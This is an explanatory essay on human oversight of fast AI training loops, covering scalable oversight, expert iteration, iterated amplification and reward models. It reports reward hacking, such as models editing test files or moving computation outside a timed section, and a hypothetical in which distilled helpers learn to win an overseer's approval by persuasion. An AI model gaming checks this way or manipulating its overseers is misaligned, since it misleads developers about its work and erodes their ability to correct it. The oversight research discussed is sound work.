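# Human oversight of optimisation loops that run faster than people can check

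## Why people cannot supervise a fast optimisation loop step by step

An optimisation loop repeatedly proposes a change, scores it and keeps what scores better, without a person taking part in each step. AI companies train language models with such loops, and they have begun to let teams of AI agents do research by repeatedly varying an experiment and keeping whatever raises the score. A computer can take millions of these steps while a person judges a few hundred. People still decide what a loop is for and are responsible for what it produces, so they need ways to steer it without watching every step. Researchers call the search for such methods scalable oversight. The overseer is whoever does the judging, either a person alone or a person helped by AI systems.

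### One turn of the loop

Reinforcement learning, which means training by trial and score, is the standard case. For example, a language model learning to write computer programs receives a task, such as writing a function that sorts a list of dates, and makes several attempts. Its policy, the rule for choosing what to do or say in each situation, determines what it writes at each point. A language model's policy is encoded in billions of numbers, and nobody can read it directly from them. One complete attempt, from the task to the finished program, is an episode. Software then runs each program against a set of tests and returns a score of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

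The policy learns in the next step, when the training algorithm compares the scores. The algorithm subtracts a baseline b, often the average score of all the attempts at that task, from each attempt's score r. The result, A = r − b, is the attempt's advantage. If four attempts score 0, 0, 1 and 0, the average is 0.25, so the successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and the others each have an advantage of −0.25. The algorithm adjusts the policy to make the choices in the successful attempt slightly more likely and the choices in the others slightly less likely. The loop then moves on to the next task without anyone having read any of the four programs.

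The score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the loop improves in place of what people want. The loop selects for programs that pass these particular tests, and most of the time those programs also work as the developer wants. But if the successful attempt passed because the model edited the test file, its advantage is still 0.75. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with an imaginary office-cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and therefore shuts its eyes. *Reward Hacking*, a web summary of Anthropic's findings on its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a real case from a test in which the model had to speed up some training code. The model moved the computation into a function that ran outside the timed part, so the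 measured speed rose sharply but the code was no better.

When a loop rewards a trick that came up by luck, that trick becomes slightly more likely in the next attempt. *SimHack* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning can find hacks that are rare at first and rapidly amplify them. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two related DeepSeek models on identical tasks and found substantially more hacking in the one trained with more reinforcement learning. This is only one pair of models, but the result is consistent with this mechanism. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa (2026) built a small environment where a model can either solve a mathematical problem or tamper with the tests, so that a researcher can count honest and dishonest passes separately. When as little as 1% of the worked examples in an earlier stage of training contained hacks, models learned to hack, and the behaviour resurfaced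 during reinforcement learning.

### A million episodes and 200 readings

Suppose a loop produces one million episodes a day and a team of people reads 200 of them, or one in 5,000. These numbers are invented but plausible. *Forge*, an account by the Chinese company MiniMax of the system behind its M2.5 model, reports a throughput on the order of millions of samples a day, with attempts lasting from seconds to hours. The longest reach 200,000 tokens (fragments of words), roughly the length of a thick novel, and would take a person about ten hours to read.

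Hiring enough people to read every episode is impractical. Even at two minutes an episode, it would take more than 4,000 people working eight-hour days. Making the loop wait for people is also impractical. If it learned only from episodes that people had scored, one day's training would take 5,000 days, or nearly fourteen years. The loop therefore has to run on a proxy, and human judgement has to come in some other way. Amodei and colleagues describe the general approach as combining a few calls to the true objective with many calls to an imperfect proxy.

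In the example, a hack that appears in one episode in 10,000 occurs a hundred times a day, but the team will see it only about once in fifty days. Each occurrence earns a positive advantage. By the time the team sees the hack daily, it appears in one episode in 200, or 5,000 episodes a day. *SimHack* dates the onset of reward hacking from the training step at which at least half of the sampled attempts show it. Anyone reading the episodes would notice the hack by then, but a great deal of training would already have reinforced it.

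Rates of cheating seem to be falling. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that found the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is good for users and for the team, but as hacks become rarer, the team is also less likely to come across one in its 200 readings.

### Wiener's argument about time

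*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960) argues that people can lose control of a machine that is no cleverer than they are if it works faster. Its author, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He rejected the belief that a machine can do only what its makers put into it and so can be corrected at any time. As evidence, he cited checkers programs that could beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. He granted that people may sooner or later understand any machine they build, but a fast machine may finish its task long before anyone works out how it did so. Human criticism of machines therefore "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant".

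An operator who can switch a machine off still needs timely information to know when to do so. Wiener illustrated this with locomotor ataxia. A patient with this condition may have healthy muscles and motor nerves and still be unable to stand, because he receives no signals about the position of his own body.

Wiener illustrated this with the sorcerer's apprentice, who makes a broom carry water while his master is away and has nearly drowned by the time the master returns. If the boy had needed to look up the counter-spell in his master's library, Wiener remarked, he might have drowned before he found it. Wiener's bottle factory example shows the same problem. The owner programs the factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He used productivity as a proxy for profit,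 and it was presumably a decent one while people were buying bottles. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a machine too fast and irrevocable to interfere with had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Arthur Samuel, the computer scientist who wrote the best-known checkers program, objected in *Science* that September. A machine "is not a genie", he wrote (reprinted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that it has no will, and that any intentions it seems to show are its programmer's or follow from them. Samuel may well have been right about that, but the argument about time doesn't depend on machines having a will. The bottle factory has none either, and it ruins its owner by doing exactly what he specified.

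A better objection is that developers can undo a training run. They save copies of the model during training, so if something goes wrong they can return to an earlier copy and lose only the computation done since. Wiener's warning was about machines that are both fast and irrevocable, and a training run is fast but mostly reversible. Being able to go back helps a good deal, provided that somebody notices the problem before the model is in use.

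Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a training error that nobody noticed in time. Anthropic tries to keep a model's chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes before it answers, out of its scoring code's input, because rewarding or punishing that text could teach the model to leave out tell-tale reasoning. During the training of Claude Mythos Preview, a technical error exposed the chain of thought to the scoring code in about 8% of episodes. The same error had already affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic is uncertain how much the error changed the final model's reasoning. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that a few person-hours should have been enough to spot the error in the earlier models.

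In the running example, an 8% error would affect 80,000 episodes a day, including about 16 of the 200 that the team reads. The team might still miss it, because the fault was in the scoring code's input and the episodes themselves could look ordinary. This failure is closer to Wiener's ataxia than to his slow driver.

### Too much to check, or too hard to judge

Amodei and colleagues introduced the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of getting safe behaviour out of a system despite limited access to the true objective. The designer knows the right objective, or at least has a way of evaluating it, such as asking a person, but evaluating it often is impractical. In their example, a cleaning robot should throw away stray candy wrappers but put aside stray cellphones. It could ask people whether they have lost anything, but it can't ask about every object on the floor. Ideally, the designer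 would measure how happy the user would be after a few hours of looking at the result in detail, but in practice the designer has to rely on a check for visible dirt.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define scalable oversight differently, as the problem of overseeing AI systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a job requires. They want supervision that stays reliable after models have reached broadly human-level performance.

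The 2016 definition treats human judgement as sound but scarce, whereas in the 2022 definition the judgement itself is in doubt. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) gives both reasons why people cannot monitor every action: AI systems operate too fast or in ways too complex to understand. Volume and difficulty are separate problems, though. Any programmer who opens the edited test file will see the cheating, so the check fails only if nobody opens it. A subtle gap in a long proof can defeat even a reader who has a whole week to look for it.

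An overseer needs to know whether the readers are checking too few episodes or missing hacks in the episodes they check, because more reading fixes only the first problem. Suppose that 10% of the million episodes contain a hack and that the readers recognise every hack they see. From a random 200 readings they would estimate the share at about 10%, give or take 2 percentage points. (The margin is √(p(1−p)/n) for a share p in n readings.) With 20,000 readings the margin shrinks to 0.2 points. Now suppose the hacks are subtle and the readers recognise only half of them. They would estimate the share at about 5%, give or take 1.5 points with 200 readings or 0.15 points with 20,000. Reading a hundred times as many episodes makes the estimate more precise, but it is still about half the true share.

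The volume of episodes and the difficulty of judging them need different remedies. People can handle volume by checking a well-chosen sample or by training a reward model, which learns from human judgements and then scores episodes in their place. Neither makes hard cases easier to judge, and a reward model will repeat the mistakes in those human judgements across a very large number of episodes. Hard cases need a more capable judge, such as a person with more time per case or with an AI system that points out flaws. That tends to make each judgement slower and more expensive, which makes the volume problem worse.

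Lack of time can turn an easy case into a hard one. Bowman and colleagues tested people on specialised exam questions, where they lacked knowledge, and on questions about a story of about 5,000 words. They had five minutes for the story, which would usually take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Excluding one unusually strong participant in each group, people working without help got 57% of the exam questions right and 49% of the story questions. The story readers had the skills they needed but were short of perhaps twenty minutes.

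It is debatable whether the volume of AI work or its difficulty will become a problem first. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that volume threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI systems produce work beyond expert understanding. They are writing about companies where AI now does much of the work of building new AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. The chain-of-thought error fits the paper's view, because any engineer on the project could have understood it. Still, that is a weak reason to put off the problem of difficulty. A policy improves as its loop runs while its readers' skill mostly stays the same, so the share of episodes they cannot judge well is likely to grow over a long run.

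### What an overseer can still change

An overseer who can't supervise every step can still improve the score, the choice of what to review and when, and the reviewer's ability to judge the work. The score applies to every episode, including those nobody reviews, so a fix to the proxy affects all million episodes the next day. When people review, and which episodes they choose, determines how far the loop can go wrong before anyone finds out. Reviewing the right episode at the right time still achieves nothing if the reviewer can't tell good work from bad. The team in the example could rewrite the tests, pick a different 200 episodes or a different hour to read them, or read them with better help.

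## The teacher and the apprentice: a supervisor who grows stronger with the learner

In the running example, the people who make the 200 daily readings have about the same skill every day, while the policy keeps improving. One remedy is to let the overseer use the policy's own growing ability, so that the overseer becomes more capable as the work gets harder to judge. People often explain this idea by comparing the overseer and the policy to a teacher and a pupil, or to an expert and an apprentice.

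### Turing's teacher

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing suggested programming something like a child's mind and then educating it, which he thought would be quicker than programming an adult mind directly. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that sixty people working at that rate would need fifty years to program the adult mind.

Teaching a machine saves labour, but Turing expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the pupil, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. A programmer doing an ordinary calculation tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing thought the teacher's picture would be least clear late in the machine's education, when the machine can do the most.

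He also saw that a teacher who can communicate only through rewards and punishments conveys at most one bit of information with each. In his example, a child who had to discover the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be very sore by the end. By this measure, a team that marks 200 episodes a day as good or bad sends the policy at most 200 bits a day, about as much as 25 typed characters. Turing therefore wanted other channels as well, such as a symbolic language for giving orders.

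### Expert iteration

Turing's teacher stays as he is while the pupil learns. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, described a method called expert iteration, in which the teacher improves too. The apprentice is a neural network that picks a move in a board game at a glance. The expert is a tree search, a program that plays out thousands of possible continuations before it picks a move. It is far slower than the apprentice and, given the same knowledge, plays better. Training repeats four steps:

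1. The current apprentice plays games against itself, and the program collects positions from them.
2. The expert searches each position and records how strongly it favours each move.
3. The program trains a new apprentice to predict those preferences from the position alone.
4. The program builds a new expert by plugging the new apprentice into the search, and goes back to step 1.

Anthony and colleagues compare this to how people get better at games. Slow study of positions improves a player's intuition, which makes the next round of study more productive because the player looks at the right moves first.

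The fourth step makes the teacher stronger. During a search, the expert repeatedly decides which move a to try next in a position s, and it picks the one with the highest value of

r(s,a)/n(s,a) + c√(log n(s)/n(s,a)) + w·π(a|s)/(n(s,a)+1).

Here n(s) is the number of times the search has visited the position, n(s,a) is the number of times it has tried the move, and r(s,a) is the total result of those tries. The first term is the move's average result so far, and the second is a bonus for moves the search has rarely tried. In the last term, π(a|s) is the probability that the apprentice gives the move, and the researchers set the weight w to 100. For a move that the apprentice rates at 0.3, this term starts at 30 and falls to about 0.3 after 100 tries and 0.003 after 10,000. The apprentice's rating therefore determines where the search looks first, but hardly matters once the search has tried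 the move many times.

They tested the method on Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, using a small nine-by-nine board. One player tries to connect the top and bottom edges and the other tries to connect the sides. They began with a plain search that simulated 10,000 games for each move and trained a network to imitate it. Without looking ahead, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search. When they added the network to the search, the combination beat the plain search in 97% of games. Consulting the network halved the search's speed, but using that time to double the number of plain simulations would have won only 56% of games.

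The apprentice was also stronger when the expert passed on more information, which fits Turing's complaint about narrow channels. One apprentice learned only which move the expert chose, and another learned how the expert had divided its simulations among all the moves. They predicted the expert's choice almost equally well, with errors of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the second was stronger by about 50 points on the Elo rating scale, enough to win roughly 57% of games between them.

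In a longer run, later apprentices comfortably beat experts from earlier in training. The final expert won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0 when both programs used 10,000 simulations a move, and 59.3% when MoHex used 100,000. Versions of MoHex had won every Computer Games Olympiad tournament in Hex since 2009. A newer version, about 250 Elo points stronger on a larger board, was not available for the match.

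The method works only if the expert stays ahead of the apprentice. The expert's lead limits what the next apprentice can learn, and the quality of the imitation determines how close the next apprentice gets to that limit. In Hex the lead is easy to maintain, because looking ahead helps and every finished game has a winner. AlphaGo Zero, an independently developed version of the method for the game of Go, adopted a new expert only after that expert had beaten the current one. Anthony and colleagues skipped this test, which would have taken far too much computation compared with their training, and found that they didn't need it. A game at least makes such a test possible, because two experts can play each other and the rules decide who wins.

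Researchers still use such experts. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained search programs on board games and turned the records of their searches into written reasoning. They discarded any record that they couldn't reproduce by replaying the moves. A small language model trained on this material improved its average on six mathematics benchmarks from 24.1 to 36.6, although the material contained no mathematics problems. Its win rate at unfamiliar games rose from 15% to 45%. The gains varied between models. The search programs had finished their own training, so these teachers did not improve alongside the language model, but they could supply better reasoning than the model's own without anyone having to judge the moves.

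### What a human apprenticeship supplies

A joiner's apprentice works at roughly the joiner's speed. If the apprentice takes a day to make a drawer, the joiner can spend ten minutes checking it and catch a mistake before the apprentice repeats it in the next one. The loop in the running example finishes 5,000 pieces of work for each one the team reads.

The joiner can also leave a lot unsaid. He can tell the apprentice to make a drawer sturdy without adding that it shouldn't be nailed shut, because the apprentice has used drawers all his life. A language model's training text covers drawers too, but reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scored well, including interpretations of the instruction that no person would have thought of.

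A joiner can see when his apprentice has made a loose joint, and if he asks how it happened, he will usually get a roughly true answer. The apprentice also takes years to become good, so by the time he can do work that the joiner can't properly judge, the joiner has known him long enough to have some idea of whether to trust him. The checkers programs that worried Wiener needed only 10 to 20 hours to overtake their programmer.

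Expert iteration supplies none of this, though it improves on human apprenticeship in one respect, because the master keeps getting better. That may be enough in a board game, where the rules settle who has won. Most work that people want from AI systems has no such rules, so a person has to supply the standard, and updating the network does not by itself make that person a better judge.

### A person in the expert's seat

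*Approval-directed bootstrapping*, an entry on the former mathematics and AI safety website Arbital, proposes that a weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee an agent slightly smarter than itself. That agent can then oversee a slightly smarter one, and the process can continue until the available technology, rather than the overseer, limits how smart the agents can become. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano developed the idea in a proposal called ALBA, in which a person trains a first, limited agent by supplying its rewards, and a strengthened version of that agent trains the next.

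Christiano's later and better-known version is iterated amplification. Amplification means that a person, H, answers a question with the help of several copies of the current AI system, A. Distillation means training a new system to give the same answers quickly and without the person. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique from 2018, writes one round as

A(n+1) = Distil(Amplify(H, A(n))).

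*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) uses the Go program as a model for iterated amplification. The person and the copies together take the place of the tree search, and A is the apprentice. The big difference is that iterated amplification has no game result to learn from. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) explain in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* that the objective is implicit in how the person splits up questions and combines the answers. They hope A will learn what counts as a good answer while it learns to give one.

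OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) illustrates this with securing a large computer network, a job too big for one person to do or to judge. A person could still divide it into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how those attacks might interact. The person can divide each part again until the questions are small enough to answer directly, such as whether a particular line in a log file looks suspicious.

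Training starts with these small questions. People answer them, and A learns to do the same. People then take slightly larger questions, split them, give the parts to copies of A and combine the answers. A trains on the combined answers until it can answer the larger questions without splitting them, and people then move on to even larger ones.

### One question, split in two

One simple puzzle in the 2018 experiments has 64 numbered boxes, each holding a card with the number of a box on it, with no two cards alike. On each move, the player reads the card in the current box and goes to the box it names. The task is to work out where a player who starts at box 5 ends up after 13 moves.

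Thirteen moves are six, then six more, then one. H asks a copy of A where six moves from box 5 lead, and the copy answers, say, 41. H asks another copy where six moves from box 41 lead, and it answers 17. H then reads the card in box 17, which has 30 on it, and gives 30 as the answer. If σ(x) is the number on the card in box x, and σᵏ(x) is the box that k moves from x lead to, H is using two rules:

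σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)) for an even number of moves, and σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x))) for an odd number.

At the start of training A answers at random, so its help is worthless. But H can follow two or three moves just by reading cards, and A soon learns to copy those answers. Once A is reliable on those, H can use its help to answer questions about four to seven moves. After A has learned those, H can manage 8 to 15, then 16 to 31, then 32 to 63.

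However hard the question is, H makes two requests and reads at most one card. Without A, H would have to read 63 cards to follow 63 moves. More generally, if every question splits into b parts and the splitting goes d levels deep, there are bᵈ small questions, and H deals with only the b parts at the top. With four parts and ten levels, H deals with four parts instead of about a million small questions. This is why Christiano and colleagues describe the final system, if all goes well, as approximating an exponentially large team of copies of H.

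They reduced the human effort further by training a second model, H′, to imitate H's decisions. Four processes run at once. H answers a sample of questions with A's help, and the program records every decision. H′ learns from these records. H′ and A then answer many more questions together, and A trains on the results. H′ needs fewer examples than A would need to learn the whole task from a person, because H′ learns only how to break one question into smaller ones and combine their answers. But H has to keep supplying new examples, because A's answers change during training and H′ must learn how H would respond to them.

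### The 2018 experiments

Besides the boxes, Christiano and colleagues set A four other puzzles. A had to work out the value of a variable from a chain of 64 definitions, add up a function over all inputs that matched a pattern, find the shortest route through a network of 64 points, and find which labelled point a given point was connected to. Each time, A was given a large collection of facts and a question about it, while H saw only the few facts H asked for.

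A hand-written algorithm played H and split each question according to fixed rules, so no person took part. Compared with a system of the same kind trained directly on the correct answers, A needed somewhat more training steps to learn all five tasks and about twice as much computation per question.

Over a whole training run, the stand-in for H received between 6,000 queries (for the chain of definitions) and 24,000 (for the shortest route), while the comparison system needed tens of millions of correct answers. A team that makes 200 judgements a day could answer 6,000 queries in a month and 24,000 in four months, but would need about 137 years to answer ten million.

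Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to require many more queries than their experiments did, perhaps because H′ would have to be a good language model before it could imitate a person. They also had a convenient set of training questions, which already covered every subquestion that H might ask. A developer working on network security would have to construct such a set. Christiano and colleagues also say that their experiments provide no evidence about whether people can break interesting real-world tasks into parts.

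Even so, it was not obvious beforehand that training would settle. A learns from answers it helped to produce, and no outside score corrects it if it drifts. The researchers stabilised training by letting H′ consult an average of recent versions of A instead of the newest one. That was enough for these puzzles, and A learned to answer the harder questions correctly without ever being shown the right answers to them.

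### Errors over many rounds

In the box puzzle, one wrong sub-answer usually ruins the final answer. Suppose A miscopies 1% of the answers at every level and H never notices a mistake. Each answer depends on two answers from the level below, so if a(d) is A's accuracy at level d, then a(d+1) = 0.99 × a(d)². Accuracy is 99% at the first level, falls to about 97%, 93%, 86% and 73% over the next four, and is practically zero by the tenth. It falls this fast because, in this model, the number of chances to go wrong roughly doubles with each level.

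Christiano and colleagues saw accuracy fall slightly from level to level. A was always less accurate than the combination of H′ and A that it was imitating, and that combination was slightly less accurate than A was on questions one level down. The calculation above is too pessimistic partly because it fixes the copying error at 1%. In the experiments, A kept practising easy questions while it learned hard ones, and H′ and A soon correctly answered nearly every question about two or three moves. Better answers to easy questions then improve the answers at every level above.

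H can also catch mistakes. In the shortest-route puzzle, the stand-in for H collected two suggestions for the first step and checked whether each was next to the starting point. If both were, it asked about distances and kept the closer one. When the sub-answers contradicted each other, it could return a question mark instead of an answer. Checks like these take a few extra requests and remove many random mistakes.

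Comparing copies of A doesn't reveal a mistake that they all make. If every copy underrates the same security risk, the next A learns that low rating as part of the right answer. The researchers could have spotted such drift in their puzzles because they had the correct answers, but the method is meant for tasks where nobody has them.

### Whether all work comes apart

Iterated amplification depends on a person and several copies of A doing better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues regard this as a modest requirement. Even if ten copies together do only 10% better than one, A still has something to learn from. The copies can work one after another on jobs that are hard to do in parallel, and their manager doesn't have to deal with office politics. Human organisations face both problems and still often outperform individuals.

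Their example is a choice between two designs for a public transit system. A developer who waited to see how such systems turn out would get new data only after ten years. A person could instead ask which design is more useful, which costs more and what might go wrong with each. The question about cost leads to questions about construction, maintenance and disruption, and then to what comparable projects have cost. Combining the answers involves value judgements, such as how much risk to accept, which A would also learn from the person. This is a plausible way to plan a transit system, but it is less clear that all hard thinking works this way.

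The most searching criticism came from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky imagined a system of workers who each live for one day, starting out with arithmetic and bright enough to understand algebra by the evening. He asked how they could ever invent Hessian-free optimisation, an advanced way of training neural networks that requires a real understanding of calculus. He could see them doing it only by carrying out the steps of a larger program that none of them understood.

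Yudkowsky called this arrangement a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". In the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a man who speaks only English produces sensible replies in Chinese by following written instructions. Yudkowsky argued that if a worker doesn't understand what the bureaucracy is doing, the worker's kindness and honesty make no difference to the outcome, just as the man in the room can't use his Chinese replies to order the dish he likes.

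Christiano agreed that trustworthy parts don't guarantee a trustworthy whole. He argued that when a system goes bad, it is because something in it is optimising for the wrong thing. His plan was to build weak agents that do no harmful optimising, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. He thought his real disagreement with Yudkowsky was over how far thinking can be divided up, and he hoped to settle it by finding simple tasks on which they expected different results and running the experiment.

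For oversight, the one-day workers would only have to check Hessian-free optimisation, which may well be easier than inventing it. But they would still have to understand it, and notes passed from one day's worker to the next seem unlikely to replace a few months of studying calculus.

There is little evidence from people. The non-profit Ought tried something roughly like this, and sceptics count the results as a failure. Molfetta and colleagues' success with search experts doesn't help here, because it relied on the rules of a board game for checking. In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano invited arguments against his approach and listed obstacles that might make it unworkable, including the possibility that amplification might be unable to handle some important parts of cognition.

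### Whether the copy keeps the teacher's aims

Critics disagree about which half of the method is weaker. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* raises no real objection to distillation and treats its success as an empirical question, but a commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* thought that making distillation safe was the hardest challenge.

Yudkowsky found imitation attractive because an exact copy of a trustworthy person would be exactly as trustworthy as the original, which is not true of a system trained to win that person's approval. Suppose that a developer trains an AI system to write programs that solve a Rubik's Cube. It is easy to test whether a program solves the cube, but much harder to test whether it also does something else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send out mobile phone signals. An exact imitation of an honest programmer would avoid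 this problem because it would add nothing that the programmer wouldn't have added.

But exact imitation is very difficult. Yudkowsky pointed out that it is easier to build a Go program that beats the historical master Shusaku than one whose play a scholar can't tell from his. He concluded that a system able to copy a person exactly would already be powerful enough to be dangerous. A copy that is only good enough to fool human inspectors doesn't protect against flaws they can't see.

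Christiano, who invented the approach, accepted most of this and said he didn't rely on distillation to preserve good aims through perfect imitation alone. He hoped that an amplified overseer, being smarter than the system it was training and able to inspect that system's internal workings, could recognise an action with a hidden purpose. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) builds a similar check into the method by having the amplified overseer inspect the model as it changes. Christiano also hoped that developers could find the situations in which a system was most likely to behave badly, or show that there were none. He called both problems hard and conceded that if either turned out to be impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

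*Problems with Amplification/Distillation* questions whether "preserving alignment" has a definite meaning. A spam filter serves its users well as long as it can't influence who sends or receives messages, but it might not if it could. Each round of amplification raises the same problem. A developer may be able to show that A(n+1) is as safe as A(n) when it does the same tasks with the same powers, but the purpose of the extra round is to give A(n+1) harder tasks and more powers.

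The critique also describes how the helpers could come to manage the person. Suppose H asks several copies of A for a plan and stops as soon as one produces a plan H likes. Distillation then favours whatever wins H's approval quickly. After a few rounds, A might be better at persuading H than at planning, even if no copy set out to deceive. As in the example of the edited test file, the loop would be optimising a proxy, in this case H's approval. By then H would also be relying on A for summaries and predictions, so the tools for noticing the problem would have the same fault. One possible defence is to have AI systems debate each other in front of H.

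A commenter on the critique replied that Christiano wanted each A to be corrigible, meaning that it tries to help its user and keep the user in control, rather than to learn a complete set of human values. Small errors in learning this attitude might do less harm than small errors in learning values, because a system that still tries to keep people in control would let them correct its other errors. The commenter warned that this advantage might be illusory.

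Safeguards also slow training. Yudkowsky recalled that Christiano had earlier suggested training a million predictors and using their disagreements to weed out the dishonest ones, which would require about a million times as much computation. Christiano agreed that this was out of the question and thought even a tenfold slowdown would be almost hopeless. Presumably a developer who accepted one would fall behind others who didn't. Amplification only doubled the computation per question in the 2018 experiments, so making the copies trustworthy will probably add more computation than amplification does.

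In those experiments A learned by imitating the amplified overseer's answers. Christiano and colleagues suspected that in many important applications developers would instead learn a reward function from the overseer's judgements and train A to maximise it. A could then find better answers than the overseer could have given, but it could also find answers that score well without being good.

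## Reward models: a learned substitute for the human inside the loop

A reward model scores the loop's work in place of people, so a few thousand human judgements can guide millions of episodes. It also makes mistakes, and a policy in training tends to exploit them, so people have to keep correcting the reward model while the loop runs. The further a policy can improve against a fixed reward model before it starts getting worse, the longer people can wait to step in.

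### Reward on a few episodes

Amodei and colleagues described the underlying problem as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the policy receives its true reward on only a small fraction of episodes but its performance counts on all of them. In the running example, the fraction is 200 in a million. The team could train on those 200 alone, but the policy would learn very slowly. The challenge is to use the 999,800 unscored episodes as well, ideally learning almost as fast as if somebody had scored every one.

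The most direct solution is to train a reward model on the scored episodes and use it to predict scores for the rest, giving less weight to uncertain predictions. The system can also learn which easily obtained signals predict the one that is hard to obtain. A cleaning robot, for instance, could learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts a person's detailed evaluation quite well, and later that a check for visible dirt predicts it nearly as well and takes even less effort.

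Amodei and colleagues hoped that this would also discourage concealment. A robot that hides a mess under the rug gets a pleased reaction, but that reaction no longer predicts the detailed evaluation, so a robot that optimises for good evaluations has an incentive not to hide the mess. This works only if some of the detailed evaluations include looking under the rug.

They proposed starting with an easy task, such as balancing a pole with the reward visible on a random 10% of episodes. Within a year, two of them had helped do something much harder.

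### Learning from pairs of clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained policies to control simulated robots and play Atari video games without ever seeing the score. A person watched two clips of the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. Three processes ran side by side:

1. The policy acted, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to earn more reward from the reward model.
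2. The program picked pairs of clips from this behaviour and sent them to a person.
3. The reward model trained on the comparisons the person had made so far.

The policy trained on the reward model's current predictions, so training never had to wait for the person. New comparisons improved those predictions as they came in.

The reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals for the two clips, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

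P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

The loss for each comparison is −log of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, and training minimises the sum of these losses. For example, if the clips' total scores are 2 and 1, the model gives the first clip a 73% chance of being picked. If the person picks it, the loss is 0.31. If they pick the second, the loss is 1.31, and training lowers the first clip's score and raises the second's. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, with games in place of comparisons. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so that a careless click wouldn't distort the scores too much.

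With 700 human comparisons, the policies nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the robotics tasks. The Atari games were harder, and results were mixed even with 5,500 comparisons. In Qbert, the policy never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. But in the racing game Enduro, human feedback beat a standard algorithm that used the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car. A one-legged robot also learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour, although it is unclear how to write a reward function for a backflip.

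People judged less than 1% of the policy's behaviour. In the Atari runs, they compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, which is 275,000 steps out of 50 million, or about 0.55%. Each comparison took three to five seconds. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing, so reducing the human time further would have saved little money.

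Christiano and colleagues also tested what happens when people give all their feedback at the start and the reward model then stays fixed. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so rallies repeated the same moves forever. The reward model had learned from clips of a beginner and picked up only part of what makes play good. As the policy improved, it reached situations that those clips didn't cover. The researchers concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training.

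### The point where more training does harm

The Pong policy is a case of overoptimisation, which means optimising a proxy so far that performance on the true objective stops improving and then falls. Overoptimisation is hard to measure because it requires knowing the true objective at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large reward model in place of the human. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and used the gold model to measure the policies' true performance.

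Gao and colleagues measured how far each policy had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the outputs y that the current policy π produces, where π₀ is the starting policy and the logarithm is natural. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed. If the policy now gives only the kinds of answer that it used to give once in a thousand attempts, the divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

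They tried two ways of optimising. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. The divergence is then log n − (n−1)/n, which is about 5.9 nats for a thousand answers. The other way was reinforcement learning. The true reward R, measured from a starting value of zero, followed a different curve in each case:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

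The constants a and b depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. The researchers guessed the first formula from data with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

Take the reinforcement learning formula with the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.5:

| Distance d | KL divergence (nats) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
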